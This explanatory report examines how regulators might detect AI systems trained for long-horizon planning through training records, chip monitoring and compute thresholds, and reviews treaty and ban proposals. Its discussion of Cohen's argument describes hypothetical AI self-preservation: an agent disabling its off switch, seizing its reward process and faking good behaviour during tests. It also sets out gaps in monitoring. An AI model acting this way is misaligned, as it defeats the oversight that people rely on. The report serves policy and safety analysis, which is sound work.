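# Detecting long-horizon planning by monitoring AI training and compute

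## Training, compute and planning: the concepts needed

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for results many steps, or many days, ahead. Some researchers think an AI system that does this well would be the most dangerous kind, because it might pursue a goal its developers did not intend and hide this during testing. This concern motivates proposals to restrict long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms that produce plans and prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Enforcing such a restriction requires a way to find out who is building these systems. One way is to test finished systems. Another is to monitor their development by reading training records, taking measurements from the chips used, and examining the model as it changes.

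### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, with a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Running a model without changing its weights is called inference. Changing the weights is called training, and a training run is one continuous process of adjusting them.

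A model is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. Developers track progress with the loss, a measure of how far the predictions miss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

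Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are used for any one token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the 23.4 billion weights and the 23.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training run used 6,144 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for just under four weeks. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Kaplan, whose figure appears in a Chinese news report,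 IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably, so developers train it further. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the full sequence for a small coding model from the software company JetBrains. JetBrains pretrained the model on about 10.6 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on worked examples such as conversations and code edits, and then used reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model acts, a grader scores the result, and training adjusts the weights so that the model scores higher. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgement. Preference tuning, which many developers add, uses a judge that has been trained to recognise what people like. RL with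 verifiable rewards uses a program such as a software test, so it requires only tasks and a way to mark the model's answers, without correct answers for the model to learn from.

Measurements of pretraining don't capture what reinforcement learning adds, which can be a lot. In figures reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, so the three predicted text about equally well. On a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on how low pretraining loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws relied heavily on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to build stronger systems, just as companies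 were turning to other methods.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Mellum 2 is small enough to be a clear example. At each step, the system draws 256 tasks and the model attempts each one 16 times, producing 4,096 recorded attempts, called rollouts. In a rollout, the model might write code, run it with a tool, read the output and try again, for up to ten turns. All of this is inference, and it runs on chips that JetBrains set aside for it.

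The next step is grading. Programs on a separate cluster run a coding task's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Another language model judges free-form answers. In one collection of coding tasks that JetBrains wrote, the reward is the fraction of tests that pass.

The rollouts and their rewards go to the trainer chips, where the algorithm computes each attempt's "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean reward of the other fifteen attempts in its group. If four attempts pass and earn 1 while twelve fail and earn 0, a passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a failing one has 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the system discards the group. Finally, the trainer chips send the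 new weights to the inference chips, which produce the next rollouts with a slightly different model.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a test that passes at the very end strengthens the first decision as much as the last. The training horizon is how long after a decision a reward can arrive and still strengthen or weaken it. In a recipe like this one, the horizon depends on how long an attempt may run. Other kinds of RL also discount later rewards, which shortens the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of its value (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

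Larger systems run the stages of this loop at the same time. Reflection configured up to 1,920 GPUs for training Beam and 8,576 for inference, with about 110,000 rollouts running at once. New weights went directly from the trainers' memory to the inference GPUs in about 12 seconds, while long rollouts were still running. On average, the training tokens came from a version of the model five updates old. The system periodically saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it could restart. Post-training produced more than 100 million rollouts in total. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a much smaller version of the loop, which runs on a single machine with two GPUs for training and six for producing rollouts.

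Producing rollouts thus uses most of the chips, and often takes most of the time as well. *PEARL* (2026) reports that in one experiment on software tasks, rollouts accounted for 81.8% of the running time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training did. Rollouts are slow because the model must generate its tokens one after another and wait for its tools. Each rollout also provides little information to learn from. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that this comes to less than one bit per million tokens on attempts of a million tokens or more. Pretraining, by comparison, gives the model a correct token to learn from at every position in the text.

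Chips that produce rollouts do much the same calculation as chips that answer customers. They are part of training because their scored attempts go to the chips that update the model, and new weights come back. The two groups of chips can be in different buildings. *RollArt* (2025) runs rollouts and training on separate GPU clusters and transfers weights between them. Chips can also change roles. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system of the same name that moves GPUs between rollouts and training as demand changes. A monitor who sees only one cluster, or only one hour, may therefore see nothing but inference in the middle of a training run.

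### Long tasks, and what planning adds

A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Suppose a small firm wants an online booking system that a good programmer would need four days to build. The firm gives the job to an agent, a language model that can use tools to open files, run commands and read the results. The agent sets up a database, writes the pages, tests them, fixes a bug that lets two bookings collide, and continues through several hundred such steps. Researchers would usually rate this as a four-day task, even though the agent may finish it in hours.

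Developers now train models on tasks roughly like this. Wang and colleagues contrast fixing a single fault in existing software, which takes tens of interactions, with building a whole code repository, which takes hours, hundreds of interactions and around a million tokens. That can be more text than the model can take in at once, so the surrounding software summarises older work and passes parts of the job to sub-agents. When Alibaba trained its largest Qwen model this way, at 700,000 tokens per rollout, the model's score on a test of building repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. By comparison, Mellum 2's rollouts stopped at 40,960 tokens even in the longer of its two RL runs, and those of *Arctic-SWE* stopped at 131,072.

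A long task doesn't necessarily require planning. An agent could build much of the booking system by reacting, fixing faults when tests fail and writing pages when they are missing. But on the first day it has to decide how to store the time of a booking. Local time is simplest and will pass every test that week, but it will break the calendar link that the firm wants on the fourth day for customers in other countries. A planning agent works out such consequences beforehand, compares several courses of action, and takes the first step of the best one, even if that step is slower or looks worse at the time. Most of its actions may be the same as a reacting agent's. Researchers disagree about exactly what separates planning from reacting and how to measure planning.

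An agent that works for hours may still need human direction. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks on which its agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level research planning was a minimal share of the work its researchers handed over to agents.

### Where a monitor could look, and who could look there

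Evidence about a training run can come from four sources. The first is the run's design and records, which include the choice of data and tasks, the reward, the permitted length of a rollout, the logs and the saved checkpoints. The second is the chips, which produce physical signals such as power draw, heat and network traffic, and also report some readings about themselves, called telemetry. The third is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. These may contain information about what the model will do later. The fourth is the model's behaviour, meaning what it writes and does in its rollouts.

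The developer can look in all four. Reflection had a judge model inspect rollouts that passed their tests, gave no credit for correctness to those that had cheated, and monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar routine, which tracks flags for misaligned behaviour from one RL step to the next and helps the company decide whether to continue or modify a run. Outsiders see this material when the developer lets them. Anthropic invited the research group METR to study its internal data in 2026. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the resulting report and that this made METR's work harder to check.

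A cloud provider, which rents out chips, knows who its customers are and what they pay for, and can measure its own hardware, but it does not ordinarily see what a customer's job contains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "highly feasible" for using such billing data and metadata, partly because providers already collect them to run their business and catch fraud. Coverage is incomplete because a developer with its own data centre has no provider, and a customer can split a job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole.

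A regulator's access to information depends on what the law lets it demand from the developer or the provider, and its authority normally ends at the border. A foreign verifier, such as a treaty inspectorate, starts with much less access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists what such a body could use: documents from data-centre suppliers, satellite and infrared images, security cameras, and inspections for hidden rooms. An underwater site, or training spread over many small clusters, would be hard to detect from images.

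A state that hosts a data centre will not want foreigners to read its companies' secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme that tries to solve this problem. The verifier records a timestamped hash of all traffic into and out of the data centre. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The operator declares its workloads and must later show, on request, that they correspond to the hashed traffic. This provides raw evidence of how the operator used its compute, but the verifier must check separately whether the declared work complied with a rule.

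| Party | Design and records | Chip signals | Activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Everything on its own chips; on rented ones, what the provider passes on | Everything | Everything |
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, billing, metadata of jobs | Its own hardware | Ordinarily nothing | Ordinarily nothing |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Reports from operators, or inspection | Only with access to the model | Reports, samples or tests on demand |
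| Foreign verifier | Declarations, supplier documents | Images from above; cameras and traffic records if the host agrees | Nothing, unless a treaty grants it | Nothing, unless a treaty grants it |

### What a monitor has to establish

A monitor looking for a planner has to establish whether training is happening, then what kind of training it is, and then whether it produces a planner. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next.

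Beam's RL campaign illustrates the difficulty. To know that Reflection was training, an observer would have had to notice weights flowing to several thousand chips that were otherwise doing inference. Identifying the kind of training would have required continued observation, because the mixture of tasks changed five times. The model practised only mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of the run, then only software engineering for about the next eighth. Even a complete list of the tasks would not have revealed all the resulting abilities. The first 83% of the run included no web-browsing tasks, yet by then the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, had risen from 50.1 to 57.9. If practice at other tasks can improve browsing, it can presumably improve planning too.

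Proposals for international verification mostly settle for the first of these findings, with a size threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule. The report instead proposes that verifiers make sure no one is using AI chips for a large training run. They would first exclude hardware too weak to support one, such as a personal computer, and then check the rest. An inspector might be able to do this, but the check would not detect planning. A size limit would also restrict a large run that produces only a text predictor more severely than a smaller run that rewards a model for completing a project.

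## Proposals to restrict or watch the training of long-term planners

The best-known proposal to single out planners is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published in *Science* in April 2024. They argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They think nobody could safely test such a system once it existed.

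### The argument for stopping planners before they can be tested

Cohen and colleagues do not specify how long a period a plan should serve its goal over for a system to count as a long-term planning agent (LTPA). They also set no minimum level of skill, so a program that schedules thirty years of maintenance for a bridge could qualify. The proposed ban therefore covers only LTPAs that are also capable enough to escape human control.

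The further ahead an agent plans, the more reward it can gain by preventing its own shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for each day it runs, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that someone switches it off permanently. If only the next ten days count, the agent expects to lose about 0.05 units to that risk, and almost any effort to prevent a shutdown would use up more reward than it saved. If 1,000 days count, the expected loss is about 368 units, more than a third of the total. The agent could give up a month's reward to disable the off switch and still expect to earn far more overall. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced system built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process if it gets the opportunity. They extend this to LTPAs in general, because an agent with almost any long-term goal does better if nobody can interrupt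 it.

Cohen gave a fuller version in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, based on an earlier paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. He assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. The agent does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the physical process that delivers the reward, and it can test this without losing much. He also assumes that some course of action available to the agent would succeed in taking control. Cohen argues that such an agent would probably take that course and set its reward to the maximum. After that, it would mainly want to make interruption less likely. The chance of interruption never reaches zero, so the agent could always use more energy, and human extinction would be a likely side effect.

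The assumption about interfering with reward is the easiest to dispute. Cohen finds it much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they asked for. It might also be false of language models. The RL loop described earlier makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable, which can work even if the model has no concept of reward and no desire for more of it. Cohen answers that an agent that considers different possible sources of its reward should perform better in a complicated world, so more capable agents are more likely to do so. Today's models don't provide enough evidence to tell whether this prediction is right.

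The next part of the argument is about testing whether an agent would escape. A tester could give the agent a real chance to escape, but a capable agent might succeed. The tester could instead simulate the chance, so that the agent's actions do not have the effects it expects, but this works only while the agent is fooled. An agent that recognises the test and wants to be deployed has good reason to behave well until it is. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, presents this dilemma as the paper's central point.

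Cohen added on the podcast that a good record in simulated tests would offer little reassurance. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the most advanced agents of the day, and the first agent to recognize the simulation could make them all irrelevant. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is already common enough that developers report it.

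The dilemma undermines a passed test much more than a failed one. If an agent tries to escape from a sandbox, the tester has learned something important and can shut the agent down. The dilemma also doesn't affect evidence that the agent has no chance to shape. An agent can hide what it would do if it could escape, but it can't change the record of which behaviour its developers rewarded, or for how long, unless it has already gained access to their systems. This is a reason to look at training as well as the finished system. Cohen and colleagues go further, arguing that if no test could show that a planner is safe, nobody should build one until better science exists.

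### Turning the definition into a rule

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls to stop developers from building prohibited long-term planning agents (LTPAs). In a passage quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), they say that a system should count as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources in training that it might have dangerous abilities. A regulator could then act before a system displayed such an ability. This criterion follows from the testing dilemma, since a rule that required observing the ability would depend on tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

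On the podcast, Cohen explained how a regulator might estimate "enough". It would list the capabilities that indicate an agent could escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and training regime needed to produce an agent with those capabilities. Compute is one possible measure of resources, though he called it rough and crude. He suggested that regulators might one day be confident that nothing below a certain number of FLOP posed a real risk, and vaguely placed that number between "10 to the 20 something" and "10 to the 30 something". Above that number, nobody would be allowed to run an algorithm that would produce arbitrarily competent plans unless the regulator could rule out escape.

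Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate humans, however large they are. He accepts that such a system might need more than human intelligence. For instance, knowing more about 1946 than most readers do helps in predicting the next word of a 1946 newspaper. But a good imitator uses this intelligence to produce what a human would, so its actions advance a goal about as well as a human's would. By this reasoning, a regulator could let a developer pretrain a very large model on human writing and could intervene only at the RL stage.

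In practice the exemption for imitators would be narrow. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but getting most of their strength from imitation, and developers have since put far more into RL. He also conceded that retraining an imitator towards another objective might unlock its hidden abilities, and might be easy. An exempt model could then need little further training to become a prohibited one, so a regulator would need to know who had copies and what they did with them. A regulator who checked only for the absence of a reward would also miss a model trained to imitate the recorded rollouts of a planning agent, even though that agent may plan better than any human.

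Cohen has also proposed Boxed Myopic AI, a design that uses RL without long-term incentives. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its reward counts only what happens during the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. This is the agent from the earlier example whose reward covers ten days, with the added precaution that it can't influence anything beyond the room in that time. Cohen admits that a business would find the arrangement inconvenient. The design shows why a rule against long-term planners would need to account for the training horizon, because two runs with the same model and the same amount of compute could create very different incentives depending on when the episode ends.

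### An agreement based on compute

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

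These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, would both have exceeded the upper limit. Reflection's Beam would exceed it on pretraining alone. Scher and colleagues defend the low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time any such agreement takes effect, so they would let the parties change the thresholds.

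To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move every large group of them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia GPUs that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 running at half their maximum speed would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in about two years.

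*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares Scher and colleagues' agreement with seven other proposals for international verification. Four of the eight specify thresholds: that agreement and the three proposals whose lead authors are Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 10²³ in post-training | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
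| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The prohibited totals differ by a factor of 1,000. Limits on speed give inspectors time because a cluster running at Aguirre's maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Miotti's maximum would need more than three years.

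None of these thresholds would let an observer tell from the training job itself whether the model being trained is a planner.

The agreement's cap on post-training comes closest to targeting long-term planners, because developers do reinforcement learning at that stage. But the cap applies equally to a run that trains a model to be polite and one that rewards it for finishing week-long projects.

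The cap would also allow substantial training on long tasks. Generating a token and learning from it takes about eight FLOP per active weight, so 10²³ FLOP would be enough for a model of Beam's size to make roughly five million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, ignoring the extra compute needed to handle long texts. At Mellum 2's 4,096 attempts per step, that is about 1,300 training steps. Alibaba's model improved markedly at building repositories in 48 steps. Such a run would exceed the 10²² threshold and so would need approval, but the reviewing officials would still have to decide what counts as a planner.

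Monitoring under the agreement starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because most of the chips it uses are doing inference. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. People who know a project's purpose might reveal an attempt to build a planner sooner than chip monitoring would.

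Cohen's proposal names a relevant property of a training job, its training regime, but in the interview he did not say what a monitor would measure to identify it. According to Osogami, training compute is the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues offer for deciding whether a long-term planning agent is too dangerous. Both proposals therefore use compute as a proxy for the danger they are meant to address.

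### How well compute works as a stand-in

Existing law has used compute more mildly, to decide which developers must give the government information. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and its provider must meet extra obligations such as supplying technical documentation. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

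Osogami explains the assumption behind such thresholds. If experience shows that models trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP carry very little risk, a regulator might accept models trained with up to 10²⁵, assuming that a tenfold increase won't change the risk much, whatever else the developer does differently. This assumption is reasonable for models that share an architecture and differ mainly in size and quantity of data. It fails when a new method produces the same abilities with much less compute, or when the developer changes what it rewards.

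Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is strong evidence of the first kind of failure, because some of those models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, and thinks that would be reasonable.

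A lower threshold would catch more of the models that matter, but it would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Some treaty proposals allow for this, including one by Miotti and Wasil, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), under which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about which compute to count. Some would count only pretraining, while others would include post-training and even the compute used to run the model. For anyone worried about long-term planners, this choice matters more than the exact threshold, because a count that stops at pretraining omits the stage at which a model practises long tasks.

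Pretraining loss has the same weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs, but it leaves out what RL adds. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

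Limiting only pretraining could make matters worse. Kaplan warned, as IT之家 reports, that it might push developers to rely more on RL, where badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goal. Anthropic's larger models also scored slightly lower for misalignment in its automated tests, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that larger models are also better at noticing tests, which may explain part of the trend. If the trend is real, a size limit would mostly restrict the models that behave best.

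Compute is still useful for monitoring because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which a government can find and count. It can't find and count a model's plans in the same way. A compute threshold can reduce the number of runs that need a closer look, provided it is low enough and counts the compute used in post-training.

### Planning that happens after training

Osogami's main objection is that much of an agent's planning ability may come from computation at the time of use. A developer can surround an ordinary language model with software that searches for a good plan. In the simplest version, the model writes many plans and the software keeps the best. In Monte Carlo tree search, the software tries different sequences of steps, scores where they lead, and spends more computation on the promising ones. The resulting system could meet Cohen and colleagues' definition of an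 LTPA without further training of the model.

The compute involved is small compared with training. If a model of Beam's size wrote 1,000 alternative plans of a million tokens each, it would use roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, again ignoring the extra compute needed for long texts. That is about one part in 70,000 of the compute used to pretrain the model. Monitoring training runs would not detect this, and monitoring chips would show only that a customer was using a model heavily.

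Regulators could also try to limit inference compute, but Osogami sees four problems with this. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship depends on the task, the model and the search method. Several people can also run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. The end of a run is hard to define, because an agent can store its results and use them in the next run. Finally, an agent that keeps learning can turn search into training. Once it has found a good sequence of steps, it can adjust the model to produce that sequence directly, so the next search starts from a stronger position.

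Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a human steps in. If regulators have good evidence that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, they could allow 100, and so on. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a command to another program, and leave out those that don't, such as generating a single token. When agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions, although Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

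This rule has the advantage of regulating something an operator can record. But the step from 99 actions to 100 depends on the agent not changing its behaviour as the limit rises, and Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a chosen date. A hundred safe actions by such an agent would be poor evidence that its later actions will be safe. The rule also applies mostly at deployment, so it leaves open whether regulators should allow anyone to train the agent.

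If the objection is right, a clean training record might show that a developer never rewarded a model for long tasks, but not that nobody could later turn the model into a planner. However, training on long tasks and adding search probably support each other. A model trained on long tasks should benefit more from search, and developers who want reliable agents have been willing to pay for such training.

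### Should the rules single out planners?

Cohen concedes that a ban would also prohibit harmless systems. Some possible long-term planning agents would be safe and even "magnificent", as he put it on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, but nobody yet knows how to recognise or build them. Better research would reduce the number of harmless systems banned, but he doubts that anyone can soon define the dangerous ones very precisely, and he thinks governments shouldn't wait until someone can.

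The losses from a ban depend on how "long" is defined. A ban on systems that plan over years would affect few current products, but one that included planning over hours might cover the coding agents that companies already train and sell, once they were capable enough. Scher and colleagues accept broader losses, acknowledging that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead in AI. Whether such restrictions are worthwhile depends largely on how likely an uncontrolled planner is to cause a catastrophe, and on how many of the restricted systems would have caused one.

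Some researchers doubt that long-range planning would give an AI system much extra power. In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that an AI system with long-term goals could take over only if it were far more effective than humans using AI systems that carry out short tasks. They think this is unlikely because the world is so unpredictable that greater intelligence helps a planner less the further ahead it looks. In their view, a human leader with good short-term AI tools could therefore compete with an AI strategist.

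An enormous advantage in intelligence or information might bring only a modest advantage in foresight. For example, if forecast errors in a chaotic system such as the weather double every day, a planner with measurements 1,000 times more precise than its rival's can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

An agent can prepare for the distant future without foreseeing it. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful in almost any future, and uncertainty can make them more valuable. The agent in Cohen's argument doesn't have to predict who will try to switch it off, or when, if it can prevent everyone from doing so. It can also revise its plan as events unfold, as people do. Osogami adds that AI agents can act much faster and on a larger scale than humans, so an agent might finish a plan with thousands of steps before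 much that is unpredictable happens. Parts of the world are also predictable enough to make foresight useful. For example, a programmer who stores a booking in the wrong time format can know that day what will break three days later.

The essay argues more convincingly that a planner would not easily defeat humanity than that it would have no reason to try. It also weakens one objection to a ban. If people with short-term tools can do nearly as well as long-term planners, society loses little by forgoing the planners, at least those that work over months and years. Companies that now train agents on tasks lasting hours evidently expect planning at that scale to be profitable, and a regulator who wanted to exempt such agents would need a way to tell how far ahead they plan.

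## How planning, initiative and goal-directedness could be defined and measured

To find out how far ahead an AI system plans, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities, and a system can score high on one and low on another. "Planning", "initiative" and "goal" are also imprecise, and several groups have tried to make them measurable.

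### Three kinds of horizon

The training horizon is how late a reward can arrive and still count, and the task time horizon is how long a job the model can complete. Look-ahead is how many steps or tokens ahead a model's activations represent its future output. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the activations.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a long training horizon and a short look-ahead. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 7 billion weights to reason in writing before answering. In one task, the model had to determine whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Its written reasoning was usually at least a thousand characters long, and the reward for a correct answer strengthened all of it, back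 to the first word. Yet probes predicting the answer from the model's activations did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which they were right more than 90% of the time.

The task partly explains this result. Any uncounted digit can reverse the answer, so a person counting on paper wouldn't know the answer early either. But they would know all along that they had to keep counting, and a probe for the answer would not detect that kind of plan. On easier questions, Xu and colleagues did find early signs of the answer, which they interpret as a rough guess from familiar patterns.

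Look-ahead is also short in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes for the token eight places ahead were no more accurate than guesses based on how common each token is. An agent whose activations encode upcoming text only a few words ahead might still finish a four-day job, because it can write a plan in a file and read it back a thousand steps later. The task time horizon can also exceed the training horizon. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, but the model may still carry out a long job if suitable software guides it through the steps.

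### Being able to plan, tending to plan and training to plan

Suppose someone asks an agent building a booking system to compare two ways of storing times, and it correctly works out what each would break later in the week. That shows it can plan. If it makes such comparisons when nobody asks, it also tends to plan. Its developer trained it to plan if the rewards in training came late enough, and depended enough on early decisions, that planning increased them.

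These properties can occur separately. A model can learn to plan from human writing without being rewarded for a long task, and a model trained on week-long projects might learn only to react quickly to failed tests. The definition of a long-term planning agent requires both design and preference, so a monitor who has established only one has not yet found such an agent.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to infer how a system was trained from the system itself. They reasoned that an agent must be far-sighted to do well when rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations carry one, because it has to steer towards them from a distance. Their score is a classifier's estimate of the odds that a system comes from a more goal-directed group, such as agents that are good at collecting sparse rewards, rather than a less goal-directed one.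 In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, agents with high scores tended to avoid standing still and to keep more states within reach.

They then tried a version of this on the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies with feedback on every token of a worked answer and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier trained to separate the two groups by their activations also separated copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed copies with feedback on ten tokens in between. This is evidence that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations. It is weak evidence about planning, because the copies with sparse feedback only received fewer corrections, and none of the copies had to act or wait for a reward.

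### Goal-directedness as predictability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They compare two predictions of a system's choices, one that assumes it is pursuing a particular goal and one that assumes it is choosing at random. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

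MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(D | x) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the supposed goal. D is a decision, x is the information the decision depends on, and n is the number of options.

The symbol q is a predicted policy. For each average level of success possible at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random (maximum-entropy) policy that achieves exactly that level. The prediction therefore assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves it. The term ln q(D | x) is the natural logarithm of the probability that q gave to the action the system took. It is zero if that probability was 1, and negative otherwise. Subtracting ln(1/n), the score of a random guess, shows how much the supposed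 goal improved the prediction. Σ adds up the improvements over all decisions, E averages them over the situations and actions that the policy produces, and "max over q" selects the level of success that gives the best prediction.

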